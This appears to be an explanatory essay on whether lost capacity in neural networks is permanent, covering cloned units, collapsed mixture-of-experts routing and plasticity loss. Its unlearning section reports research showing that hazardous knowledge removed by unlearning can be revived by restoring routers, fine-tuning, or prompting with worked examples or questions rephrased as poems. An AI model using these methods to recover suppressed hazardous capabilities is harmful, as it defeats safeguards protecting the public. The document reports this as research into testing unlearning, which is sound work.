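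Deep networks have some nested structure because their layers feed into one another. Ramachandran and Sra also trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Its effective rank fell in three sudden drops shortly before it began to solve problems outside its training set. They don't claim the drops caused the improvement, but the timing is consistent with a network losing distinct units while it gets better at its task.

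Their results give less support for permanent loss. When they changed the task in a toy model with six units, merged units separated again, at the speed that m − s²/2 predicts. For the transformer, they derived a condition under which Adam traps a pair of units that are already close. It held at 50 to 62% of the many points in the run where they checked it. Sudden instabilities also repeatedly interrupted the run, and each one restarted the merging. They use effective rank for such networks partly because weights rarely become exactly zero.

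### How easily networks get out

Identical units stay identical only if they receive exactly the same gradient at every step, and computers don't always guarantee this. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run. The order affects the rounding, so two identical units can get slightly different gradients. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, built an image classifier in which all the units of a layer started out identical. It reached 95.4% on CIFAR-10, the same as with random starting weights, because rounding errors alone were enough to make the units differ. With exactly repeatable arithmetic, it reached only 24.8%.

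Rounding isn't always enough. Blumenfeld and colleagues built a second classifier in which they could make any of 13 layers start by averaging all its input signals. Averaging smooths out small differences between units, so the effect of rounding fades as it passes through the network. Accuracy was 94% with no averaging layers, 45% with seven, and 30% with all 13.

Deliberately adding randomness is a more reliable way to escape. Joudaki and colleagues freed their plain networks with dropout, a common training technique that turns off random units at each step. If dropout turns off one clone and not the other, the two get different gradients. Adding random noise to the gradients also worked, and a single step with noise about 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start the escape. In vision transformers, a small disturbance also took the network off the manifold, but the network didn't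 move very far from it. They do not establish why.

The curvature of the loss around the manifold may explain the difference. If the loss rises in every direction away from the manifold, later gradient steps push the network back after a disturbance. If it falls in every direction, the manifold is unstable, and gradient steps carry the network further away. If it rises in some directions and falls in others, the manifold is mixed, and the result depends on the direction of the disturbance. Joudaki's group didn't measure the curvature, but suggests, based on its experiments, that most of the manifolds are unstable or mixed.

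Developers of language models run into the cloned-unit trap when they enlarge a model by copying its units to save on pretraining. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, doubled the width of the experts in a model with 2.5 billion weights halfway through its training on 200 billion tokens. When they copied both the incoming and the outgoing weights, the model ended with a clearly higher loss than when they set at least one of the two to random values or zeros. The copies had received identical gradients and stayed redundant. This happened under both AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser. Yu and colleagues made the copies diverge by clearing the optimiser's running averages for the new weights only and giving those weights a different learning-rate schedule. With these changes, enlarging a model cost up to 35% less than training the larger one from the start.

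In *Scaling Smart* (2024), Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues enlarged three language models to between 1.3 and 2.9 billion weights by copying their weights, and the copies drifted apart in most layers without special measures. At the start, half of the independent directions in the enlarged weight matrices were unused. By the end of training, the matrices they examined used their directions about as fully as those of a model with random starting weights. Samragh and colleagues think dropout or similar randomness was probably responsible, but they didn't test this. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes it as standard practice to add a little random noise to copied units so that they don't stay identical.

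Joudaki and colleagues extend the clone theorem to momentum and Adam but make an exception for weight decay, which could break some of the symmetries. Decay that multiplies every weight by the same factor can't break them, because equal weights stay equal and so do equal totals. But if an optimiser such as Adam rescales the decay separately for each weight, clones with different individual weights may drift apart. Ramachandran and Sra found that decay under AdamW instead helped to drive units together, since shrinking two sets of weights also shrinks the difference between them.

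A unit whose weights are all exactly zero is harder to free than a clone. Rounding has no effect on it, because zero times any number is exactly zero, and dropout has no effect because the unit already contributes nothing. Noise added directly to its weights or their gradients would free it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a unit, because repeated shrinking brings weights closer to zero without reaching it, but someone editing the weights could quickly create one.

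### What the theorems make permanent

The theorems prove that the loss is permanent under gradient training, but only for networks that are exactly inside an invariant set. For identical units and clones, the proof covers any data and any training time, but it also requires exact arithmetic, matching optimiser states and no randomness that treats the copies differently. Real training often breaks one of these conditions, so this kind of loss may not be permanent in practice.

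Anyone with access to the network can escape such a setting by adding a little noise to the weights, after which the units can separate. Joudaki and colleagues leave open whether a network that escapes this way can then learn as well as one with fresh random weights.

The theorems also concern capacity rather than capabilities. The enlarged networks in the cloning experiments started with all the capabilities of the small ones and could still learn anything the small ones could. Such a trap would permanently block a capability only if the part of the network that can still change could not learn it.

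## Experts that stop receiving input

Many large language models keep most of their weights in mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. An expert that receives no tokens gets no gradient, whatever activation function its units use, so millions of weights can stop learning at once.

### How the router chooses

A standard transformer block contains a feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with N separate networks, the experts, and a router, which is usually a matrix with one row of weights per expert. Multiplying a row by the token's current representation gives that expert's score qᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

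pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ)

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities (top-k selection) and adds up their outputs, each weighted by its expert's probability. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight of them, so it uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so with k = 2 only the first two run. Many models then rescale the two weights to add up to 1, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27.

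The same choice decides which experts learn. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, write an expert's gradient as a product:

gradient of expert j = (share of tokens that reach j) × (average gradient from those tokens)

In the example, the third and fourth experts learn nothing from this token. With rescaling, their scores get no gradient from the task either, because the weights 0.73 and 0.27 depend only on the gap between the two highest scores.

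### How a few experts take over

Random starting weights give some experts more inputs than others from the first batch. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues explain in *Robust Experts* (2025) that the experts with more inputs get more useful gradients and improve sooner. Sending them more inputs then lowers the loss, so training raises their router scores further. An expert that never scores in the top k stays roughly as it was at the start.

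Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, measured what happens if nothing counteracts this feedback. Their small classifier recognises emotions from text, speech and movement, and it uses a weighted sum of all seven experts instead of selecting a few. On average, its weights were as concentrated as if 1.88 experts had shared the work equally. In the most collapsed of the three runs they examined, one of the same two experts had the largest weight on 99.1% of test samples, and three others never had it.

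That run was also the most accurate of the six that Hussamuddin and Fayyaz trained with this design. When they changed how the classifier combined its inputs, the effective number of experts rose to 3.25, but accuracy did not detectably improve. They suggest that the experts were not learning complementary skills, which is plausible given that they had fewer than 4,000 training samples.

Language models can also have many dead experts without an obvious loss in performance. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia text and found that 165 of its 512 experts (32%) were dead. In a model of the same size with a different kind of router, only 9% of experts were dead, yet the two models predicted text almost equally well.

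### Balancing the load

Developers usually counteract collapse by adding a penalty to the training loss. A common version, which Google introduced with its Switch Transformer, is

balancing loss = N · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one expert per token, perfectly even use gives 4 · (4 · 0.25 · 0.25) = 1. If one expert receives every token with a probability close to 1, the result is about 4 · (1 · 1) = 4. Developers multiply this penalty by a small coefficient so that it doesn't overwhelm the main task.

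The penalty can prevent collapse more easily than it can reverse it. The shares fᵢ are counts and have no gradient, so the penalty can act only through the probabilities. If every token has the same probabilities, its gradient for one score is

N · pᵢ · (fᵢ − Σⱼ fⱼpⱼ)

Suppose one of four experts receives every token with a probability of 0.97. The gradient on its score is 4 · 0.97 · 0.03, or about 0.12. At a probability of 0.9997, the gradient is about 0.0012, so the push towards balance becomes about a hundred times weaker as the collapse gets worse.

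The penalty doesn't always prevent collapse either. In an image classifier with eight experts, Pavlitska's group found that the Switch loss left some experts almost unused, with or without training against adversarial images. Ternovtsii and Bilak had more success with a loss that penalises an expert only when its share of tokens leaves a set range. With 256 experts per layer, where an even share is 0.39%, they set the range at 0.05% to 0.40%. This left 0 to 6% of experts dead, and none when they also used two experts per token instead of one from the start. An earlier range had left 30% dead.

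DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, instead adds a bias to each expert's score, but only for selecting experts. After each step, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones by the same small, fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 0.001 and an idle expert scores 0.5 below an overloaded one. The gap shrinks by 0.002 per step, so tokens start to reach the idle expert after about 250 steps if nothing else changes. Because the adjustment doesn't use a gradient, it doesn't weaken as collapse gets worse. Ternovtsii and Bilak note that it also avoids interfering with the main loss, but gives developers less explicit control over each expert's share.

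Routing can collapse for individual inputs even when each expert receives an equal share of tokens overall. Suppose a model's text is split equally among biology, law, code and poetry, and each subject goes entirely to its own expert. Each expert receives 25% of the tokens and the balancing loss is at its minimum of 1, but no biology token reaches the other three experts. Developers may welcome this specialisation, but it means a capability can depend on a few experts even when the overall load is balanced.

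*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) shows that a bias applied to all inputs cannot remove this pattern, because it multiplies the odds between two experts by the same factor on every input. If the odds of expert A over expert B are 100 to 1 on biology and 1 to 100 on code, a bias that doubles B's odds changes them to 50 to 1 and 1 to 200. The odds of A over B are still 10,000 times as high on biology as on code.

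### How long recovery takes

Xu and colleagues also derive how quickly a suppressed expert can return. If x is its probability on some input, then under gradient descent with very small steps

dx/dt = x(1 − x)² · Γ, where Γ = Λ + x(1 + S)Δ

Γ combines two forces, Δ and Λ. Δ is the suppressed expert's advantage, or how much more the loss would fall if probability moved to this expert instead of to its average rival. Λ compares the rivals with one another, and is positive if those with the most probability tend to be the ones where reducing probability would lower the loss most. Their scores then fall, and the suppressed expert gains even if it is no better than average. S is the sum of the squares of the rivals' shares of the remaining probability, and lies between 0 and 1.

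The advantage Δ has little effect when x is small because softmax scales it by x twice. The gradient on the expert's score is proportional to x, and so is the change in probability per unit change in score. Λ is scaled by x only once because it acts through the scores of other experts that have substantial probability.

Let ε be the starting probability. If Γ stays roughly constant as x shrinks, the recovery time grows as log(1/ε). If Γ shrinks in proportion to x^α, where α is above zero, the recovery time grows as (1/ε)^α. Integrating the equation gives the time to reach a probability of 5%, in arbitrary units:

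| Γ | Growth of recovery time | From ε = 0.001 | From ε = 0.000001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log(1/ε) | 4.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| √x | (1/ε)^½ | 55 | 1,992 | 36 |
| x | 1/ε | 988 | 1,000,002 | 1,012 |

In the logarithmic case, log(1/ε) only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. The ratio in the table is higher because recovery ends at 5%, not 100%. In the last case, a starting probability a thousand times lower makes recovery about a thousand times slower.

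The recovery rate depends on the rivals. With only two experts, there is one rival, so Λ is zero and a steady advantage gives the slow 1/ε recovery. Λ is also close to zero if one of many rivals holds nearly all the remaining probability, or if all the rivals share it equally. Logarithmic recovery is possible if the rivals have unequal shares and the largest ones are doing worse than the rest. If Γ is zero or negative, the expert doesn't recover until something changes.

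How quickly an expert's probability recovers also depends on how training updates the router. Xu and colleagues compared update rules for two experts, one with a constant advantage of 1 over the other. Raising the better expert's probability from 0.0001 to 0.25 took about 5,000 units of time under gradient descent on the router's scores, but only half a unit when the rule changed the probabilities directly. Most of the delay therefore came from softmax rather than a flaw in the expert.

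The equation assumes very small steps and a separate score for each input, but real routers share weights across inputs, and the representations they receive keep changing. The recovery times also assume that Γ stays within fixed multiples of x^α all the way to the threshold. Xu and colleagues leave measuring Γ in naturally trained models to future work. Adam may shorten the slow recoveries, because it enlarges updates when gradients are consistently small.

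Success at the task can make collapse last longer. Xu and colleagues analyze a simplified model with one target and experts that can produce any output. They prove that every expert keeps a probability above zero if the experts learn along with the router. But the router's gradients disappear along with the error, so a suppressed expert can settle at a tiny probability because the other experts have solved the problem. New data that brings back the error can make the router start learning again.

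### Recovery in a transformer

Xu's group tested recovery in a six-layer transformer with eight experts per layer, two of which run for each token. They trained it on news articles without a balancing loss, then suppressed one expert in each of the four middle layers for 1,024 steps. They then continued training from that state, keeping the expert suppressed in some copies and releasing it in others. After another 1,024 steps, 24 of 32 released experts had returned to an average probability of at least 5%, and none of the suppressed ones had. With a cap on how many tokens each expert could process, 29 of 32 returned.

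In a further experiment, they adjusted each suppressed expert's bias to give it an average starting probability between 0.5% and 4%. They then trained two copies from the same state on the same batches, one of them normally. In the other, they averaged the router gradients of the suppressed expert and its main rival on one news topic, so that this topic could no longer directly favour either expert. Within 1,024 steps, 45% of the experts recovered with normal training, compared with 36% in the altered copies. If experts that didn't recover are counted as taking 1,024 steps, the alteration delayed recovery by an average of 44 steps (95% confidence interval 31 to 58). The cap on tokens increased the delay to 59 steps.

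With normal training and no cap, 11% of experts recovered from a starting probability of 0.5%, 23% from 1%, 58% from 2% and 86% from 4%. Lower starting probabilities clearly delay recovery, but an eightfold range is too narrow to show whether recovery time grows logarithmically or as a power of 1/ε. The experiment supports the claim that differences between router gradients drive recovery, but it doesn't test the predicted recovery times.

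Collapse is slow to reverse when an expert's probability is very low and another expert dominates. It lasts if the expert offers no advantage, or if the task no longer produces enough error to move the router. Softmax probabilities never reach zero while the scores are finite, so a collapsed router is close to an invariant set but not inside one. Under top-k selection, however, an expert can have a positive probability and still receive no tokens. Whether it receives tokens again depends on changes in the other scores, the inputs or the biases.

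### Unlearning that redirects tokens

Unlearning can cut off experts as a side effect. Training can make a mixture-of-experts model do worse on the material to be unlearned either by changing the experts that hold the knowledge or by changing the router so that it sends the relevant tokens elsewhere. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRIP* that gradient descent favours changing the router because one small matrix controls access to every expert in a layer. They also measured larger gradients on the routers than on the experts.

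Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, tracked this shift during unlearning with gradient ascent. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer handled most of the tokens in the text to be forgotten. As unlearning went on, the model used fewer and fewer of the experts it had originally chosen for that text. This happened even when the researchers froze the routers' weights, because changes in earlier layers altered the routers' inputs.

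Zhuang's group also tried training only the routers. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 42% to 25% in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 38% to 24% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although no expert's weights had changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell, from 60% to 30% and from 55% to 33% respectively. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore general damage from sending tokens to unsuitable experts, and restoring the old routers would undo all of it.

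Zhu and colleagues tested whether knowledge remained after unlearning that could also change the experts. They took questions whose routing had changed during unlearning and forced the unlearned model to use the experts that the original model would have chosen. In a conventionally unlearned model, this raised accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 26% to 37%, so some of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the bypassed experts. The test may underestimate how much stayed, because the forced experts still receive inputs from layers that unlearning has altered.

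### Making unlearning change the experts

To keep the router from avoiding the relevant experts, Zhuang and colleagues train only the expert most active on the text to be forgotten, along with its router, and add a penalty that keeps the expert in use. In Qwen1.5-MoE, this lowered WMDP accuracy to 25%. MMLU accuracy was 54%, compared with 36% for the same unlearning method without the restriction. But knowledge may be spread over several experts. When Zhu's group forced the original routing on a model treated this way, WMDP accuracy rose from 25% to 33%.

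Zhu and colleagues instead let every expert change and restrict the router. On text the model should still handle well, the experts that the router originally chose must keep the same scores, and the other experts' scores may not rise enough to put them in the top k. Afterward, forcing the model to use the original experts raised accuracy only from 24% to 27%. General knowledge accuracy was 65%, compared with 35% without the restriction and about 70% before unlearning. Freezing the router's weights instead gave a general knowledge accuracy of 32%.

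Xie and colleagues address another problem: training to preserve other knowledge may never reach the experts targeted for forgetting. By their formula, an expert that receives 40% of the tokens to be forgotten but only 2% of those to be preserved gets 20 times as much weight on forgetting as on preservation, before any overall adjustment. They therefore give extra weight to preserved tokens that reach such experts. This improved general performance by a relative 9% over the strongest alternative, at a similar level of forgetting.

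### What rerouting means for revival

If unlearning only redirects tokens to other experts, the bypassed experts keep the knowledge stored in their weights, and further unlearning gives them no gradient. Weight decay barely affects them. With the learning rate and decay that Zhu and colleagues used, 10,000 steps would shrink an idle expert's weights by at most about 0.3%.

Reviving the capability then mainly requires a change in routing. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the routers contain about 12.6 million weights, or 0.04% of the model, so someone with the original routers could copy them back. This would restore everything if nothing else had changed. Otherwise, fine-tuning on related text could raise the old experts' scores without reteaching them the material. The released experts in Xu's experiment are an encouraging comparison, since they too had learned something useful before suppression. A load-balancing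 method could also revive bypassed experts by accident if it sent relevant tokens back to them.

An attacker may not need to change the weights. When Zhu's group added five worked examples to the prompt or rephrased the questions as poems, the conventionally unlearned model scored 37 to 38%, as high as with forced routing. The model with the restricted router scored 28 to 29%. In the same tests, rewording raised the score of Zhuang and colleagues' method to 33 to 34%. Zhuang and colleagues had found no recovery when they attacked their method with 400 optimised prompts, but they used a different model and benchmark.

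If unlearning changes the experts themselves, restoring the old routes recovers little of the capability. Recovering the rest requires retraining the experts, which might not take much training. Forced routing and reworded prompts don't change the weights, so neither measures how much retraining is needed. A score of 27% under forced routing could mean that the knowledge was erased, or that it is still in the experts and a little fine-tuning would bring it back.

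## Networks that learn new material more slowly

A whole network can also become slower to learn, even if all its experts still receive tokens and few of its units are dead. *AltNet* (2025) defines this as loss of plasticity if further training cannot improve the network as effectively as it would a freshly initialised one. Under that definition, reinitialising every weight always restores plasticity, but it also erases what the network had learned. The permanence of the loss therefore depends on its severity and on whether anything milder than a full restart reverses it.

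### Thousands of tasks in a row

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gave the best-known demonstration. The experimenters turned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of tasks called Continual ImageNet. In each task, a six-layer network learned to tell two of 1,000 classes apart, such as cats and houses. It made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones as a test. The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except in the two output units, which the experimenters reset. Because they paired the classes at random, later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well.

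The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no nonlinear units, or worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reports a drop from 89% to 77%. Guessing would score 50%, so the networks could still learn each new task, but they had lost most of the benefit of being deep.

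In another test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 classes of small images, starting with five and adding five at a time. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting was not an issue. At each stage, Dohare's group compared it with a fresh network trained on the same classes. The older network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and ended 5% less accurate.

The effect was stronger in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using PPO, an algorithm that developers also use to fine-tune language models on human feedback. The experimenters changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot walked well until the first change and then got worse with each later one. When they kept the friction constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every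 episode. The robot's training data still changed in that test because the data depended on its behaviour, which kept changing.

### Continual backpropagation

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training plus a slow replacement of the least useful units. The algorithm keeps a running score for each unit:

u(new) = 0.99 · u(old) + 0.01 · |h| · Σₖ|vₖ|

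Here h is the unit's output and the vₖ are its outgoing weights. At intervals, the algorithm replaces the lowest-scoring unit in each layer by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, as in ReDo, the earlier method for recycling dormant units. The new unit therefore starts with a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of steps. In the 100-class test, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512.

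ReDo, however, selects units only by their activity. Suppose one unit has an average output of 2 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.01, while another has an average output of 0.1 and outgoing weights that add up to 3. ReDo would recycle the second unit before the first because its average output is lower. Continual backpropagation would replace the first unit before the second because its score is lower (0.02 versus 0.3).

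Continual backpropagation did best on Continual ImageNet and matched fresh networks in the 100-class test. It also kept the robot improving throughout the constant-friction test when combined with a small amount of L2 regularisation, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. L2 regularisation alone let networks keep improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the group's broader conclusion that gradient descent needs a random element to maintain plasticity, because L2 regularisation adds no randomness. Dohare and colleagues write that standard networks "gradually and irreversibly lose their diversity". But they applied each remedy from the first task onwards, so their experiments show how to prevent the loss, not how hard it is to reverse.

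### The evidence from language models

Dohare's group considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used small models for their study, which rotated through eight languages with Vietnamese as the test. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the embedding table that converts tokens into vectors. The 48 rounds of training totalled 1.9 trillion tokens. The researchers restarted the optimiser at each change of language, so any slowdown had to come from the weights and not from out-of-date running averages.

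Their measure, A, is the area under the curve of the model's error while it learns Vietnamese, so a lower value means faster learning. They report the change since the first round:

change after round k = 100 · (A(k) / A(1) − 1)

Training on other languages at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. The 53-million-weight model improved by 0.5%, and the largest by more than 1.5%. With further rounds of training, the models got worse at learning it. This decline began in the first round for models with 5 and 12 million weights, but only after the seventh for one with 83 million.

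These changes are small. For the smallest model, A was about 3, so a 1% change is an error difference of about 0.03. The choice of earlier language affected A at least as much. A was 1.7% higher for a model of that size trained only on Russian than for one trained only on English. To find when the decline began, Hernandez-Garcia's group therefore had to compare only tests that followed Chinese, German or Russian, which help about equally with Vietnamese, and average neighbouring results.

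A model is at its best when its decline begins. The 27-million-weight model began to decline after 80 billion tokens, but took until about 320 billion to become slower at learning Vietnamese than it had been after the first round.

The decline can also occur without abrupt changes of language. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on a steady mixture of all eight languages, all three eventually slowed down. The 27-million-weight model took 475 billion tokens to fall below its starting level, compared with 320 billion when the language changed abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that most experiments exaggerate the problem by switching tasks suddenly, and that gradual change makes it less serious. The delay in the 27-million-weight model is compatible with their argument.

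### A law for when the decline begins

From the eight models, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues derived a formula for the onset:

T = 0.000013 · P^0.8269

P is the number of weights outside the embedding table, and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins. For a model with one billion such weights, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model with seven billion, T is about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens. Doubling P multiplies T by 1.77.

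Both results are extrapolations. A seven-billion-weight model is 22 times as large as the largest one tested, and the formula is off by a fair amount even within the tested range. It gives 32 tasks for the 53-million-weight model, which actually lasted 54, and 138 for the largest, which lasted 118. The group also fitted other curves to the same data, and these give very different answers for large models:

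| Curve | Typical error when predicting a left-out model | Onset at 1 billion weights | Onset at 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (the formula above) | 18 tasks | 1.8 trillion tokens | 9.0 trillion |
| Straight line | 31 tasks | 1.9 trillion | 12.6 trillion |
| Logarithm of size | 25 tasks | 0.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion |

The power law predicts best, but eight points are too few to determine its exponent precisely. The standard error is 0.10, and the estimate is less than two standard errors from 1, the value that would make the onset proportional to size. It is therefore plausible, but not firmly established, that larger models bring diminishing returns. The formula also does not predict how steep the decline is once it begins.

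### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

Experiments on a larger model seem to support the formula. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, the extra pretraining reduced the fine-tuned model's performance to the level of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens, although the base model had kept improving during pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in models with seven billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

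Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues regard this as the same loss of plasticity, and note that their formula puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for the smaller size and 9 trillion for the larger. This fits the results only loosely, because Springer's group places the turning point for OLMo-1B at about 2.5 trillion tokens, and the lack of an effect in the larger models could have many explanations. A better test would be a model like Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, well past the onset of about 10 trillion that the formula gives for it.

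Springer and colleagues explain their result differently. They argue that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. To test this, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more tokens. Since the models learned nothing new in this test, slower learning cannot explain the damage.

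They show how this can happen in a two-layer linear network that learns a set of features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. If each layer is a d × d matrix of weights and the noise has standard deviation γ, then learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

(2dγ² − σ) · σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. For a feature of strength 2, the expression is −3, so learning the feature can still lower the loss considerably. For a feature of strength 0.3, it is +0.06, so learning the feature raises the loss overall once the noise is added. Late in training, only weak features are left to learn, and each one learned adds another way for noise to increase the loss.

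Fine-tuning produced a similar pattern when Springer's group taught OLMo-1B checkpoints to interpret images. Those with longer pretraining did better on images but worse on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, because they had forgotten more of their old skills. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes overtrained models as more plastic, and so more prone both to learn new features and to forget old ones. Dohare's networks, by contrast, became less able to learn new material.

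Some of Springer's results do look like a loss of plasticity. In a model with 30 million weights, very long pretraining eventually worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself in two of six datasets, even when the learning rate was tuned for that task. Loss of plasticity and greater sensitivity may both be present, but the evidence for greater sensitivity is much stronger.

Rofin and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to developers lowering the learning rate during pretraining. Sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so lowering the learning rate lets sharpness rise further. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, an estimate of sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the learning rate began to fall. Forgetting after fine-tuning increased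 at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

A falling learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Springer's small models all finished pretraining with a learning rate of zero, but those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. It doesn't explain the multilingual results, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. The fragility of overtrained models and the gradual decline in the ability to learn Vietnamese therefore probably have at least partly different causes.

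### Why no single cause fits

Dohare and colleagues looked for causes in an experiment that needed less computation, in which a network learned to read handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a new way for each of 800 tasks. As accuracy fell, up to 25% of the units died, the weights grew, and the effective rank of the layer outputs fell, meaning that they carried fewer independent signals. Each change could plausibly slow learning. But with dropout, the network lost plasticity faster even though all three measures were about the same as without dropout, so something else must have contributed.

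The language models provide further exceptions. Dormant units accumulated in the models with 53 and 106 million weights. The 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity of the three that Hernandez-Garcia's group examined closely, but its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth round, even though its performance kept getting worse. Average weight size did not consistently track performance either. It rose in the 53-million-weight model while that model was still improving, and fell in the 106-million-weight model from the eighth round to the twentieth, when its performance was declining.

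Another candidate is the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Each layer has several heads, and each head assigns shares p₁, p₂, … to the earlier positions. The entropy of those shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is zero if one position gets all the attention and about 6.9 if 1,000 positions share it equally. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call a head collapsed if its average entropy is below 10% of the maximum and lazy if it is above 90%. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-weight model but less common in the 106-million-weight one. In the 106-million-weight model, lazy heads became more common before the decline began, but in the 12-million-weight model they did so only afterward.

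In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) argue that such changes are aspects of one problem, a loss of curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature at a given point. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in a set of independent directions. In spectral collapse, nearly all of these eigenvalues shrink towards zero.

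Prakash and colleagues show why this slows learning in a simplified network that keeps the same ReLUs switched on for each input throughout training. With squared error, the error splits into independent parts, and each has its own eigenvalue λ. After K gradient steps,

remaining error = (1 − ηλ)ᴷ · starting error

With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and K = 1,000 training steps, a part of the error with λ = 1 shrinks to 0.004% of its starting size, while a part with λ = 0.01 shrinks only to 90%. If most of the error on a new task lies in directions with small λ, the network cannot learn the task in K steps.

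In an ordinary network trained on Continual ImageNet, many directions had substantial curvature at the 50th task, but only a few did by the 300th. Networks with more curvature at the start of a task also tended to reach higher accuracy on it. Prakash's group proved that scrambling the digits' pixels does not change the starting geometry that governs learning in an extremely wide version of the simplified network. This suggests that earlier training caused the collapse.

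This account connects more of the evidence than the others, but Prakash and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and a simulated robot, not on language models. It is compatible with the rise in sharpness that Rofin's group found, because sharpness concerns only the steepest direction, which can get steeper while most others flatten. None of these studies measured both changes in the same language model.

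*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on the readout, the last matrix in a language model, which turns the model's internal representation into a score for each token. Gradients from the output reach all the earlier layers through this matrix. Suppose the model is certain of token B but the correct answer is A. The signal sent back is the difference between the readout's rows for A and B. If those rows are (3, 0) and (0, 3), the signal has a length of 4.2. If they are (3, 0) and (2.9, 0.1), the length is only 0.14, so every earlier layer receives a signal 30 times weaker. Ren and colleagues found that, over long training, the readout transmitted the signals for future tasks less well as the model became less able to learn those tasks.

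### What the remedies imply about permanence

If the curvature account is right, extra training can make up for lost plasticity. In the formula above, the slow part of the error (λ = 0.01) shrinks to 0.005% of its starting size if training lasts 100,000 steps instead of 1,000. Only a direction with λ exactly zero would block progress in this model. By contrast, gradient descent cannot escape an exact clone or zero unit, however long it runs.

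When Ren's group restored the readout of models that had lost plasticity, the models recovered some of their ability to learn, and those with the most degraded readouts benefited most. This is the most direct evidence that the loss in language models is at least partly reversible.

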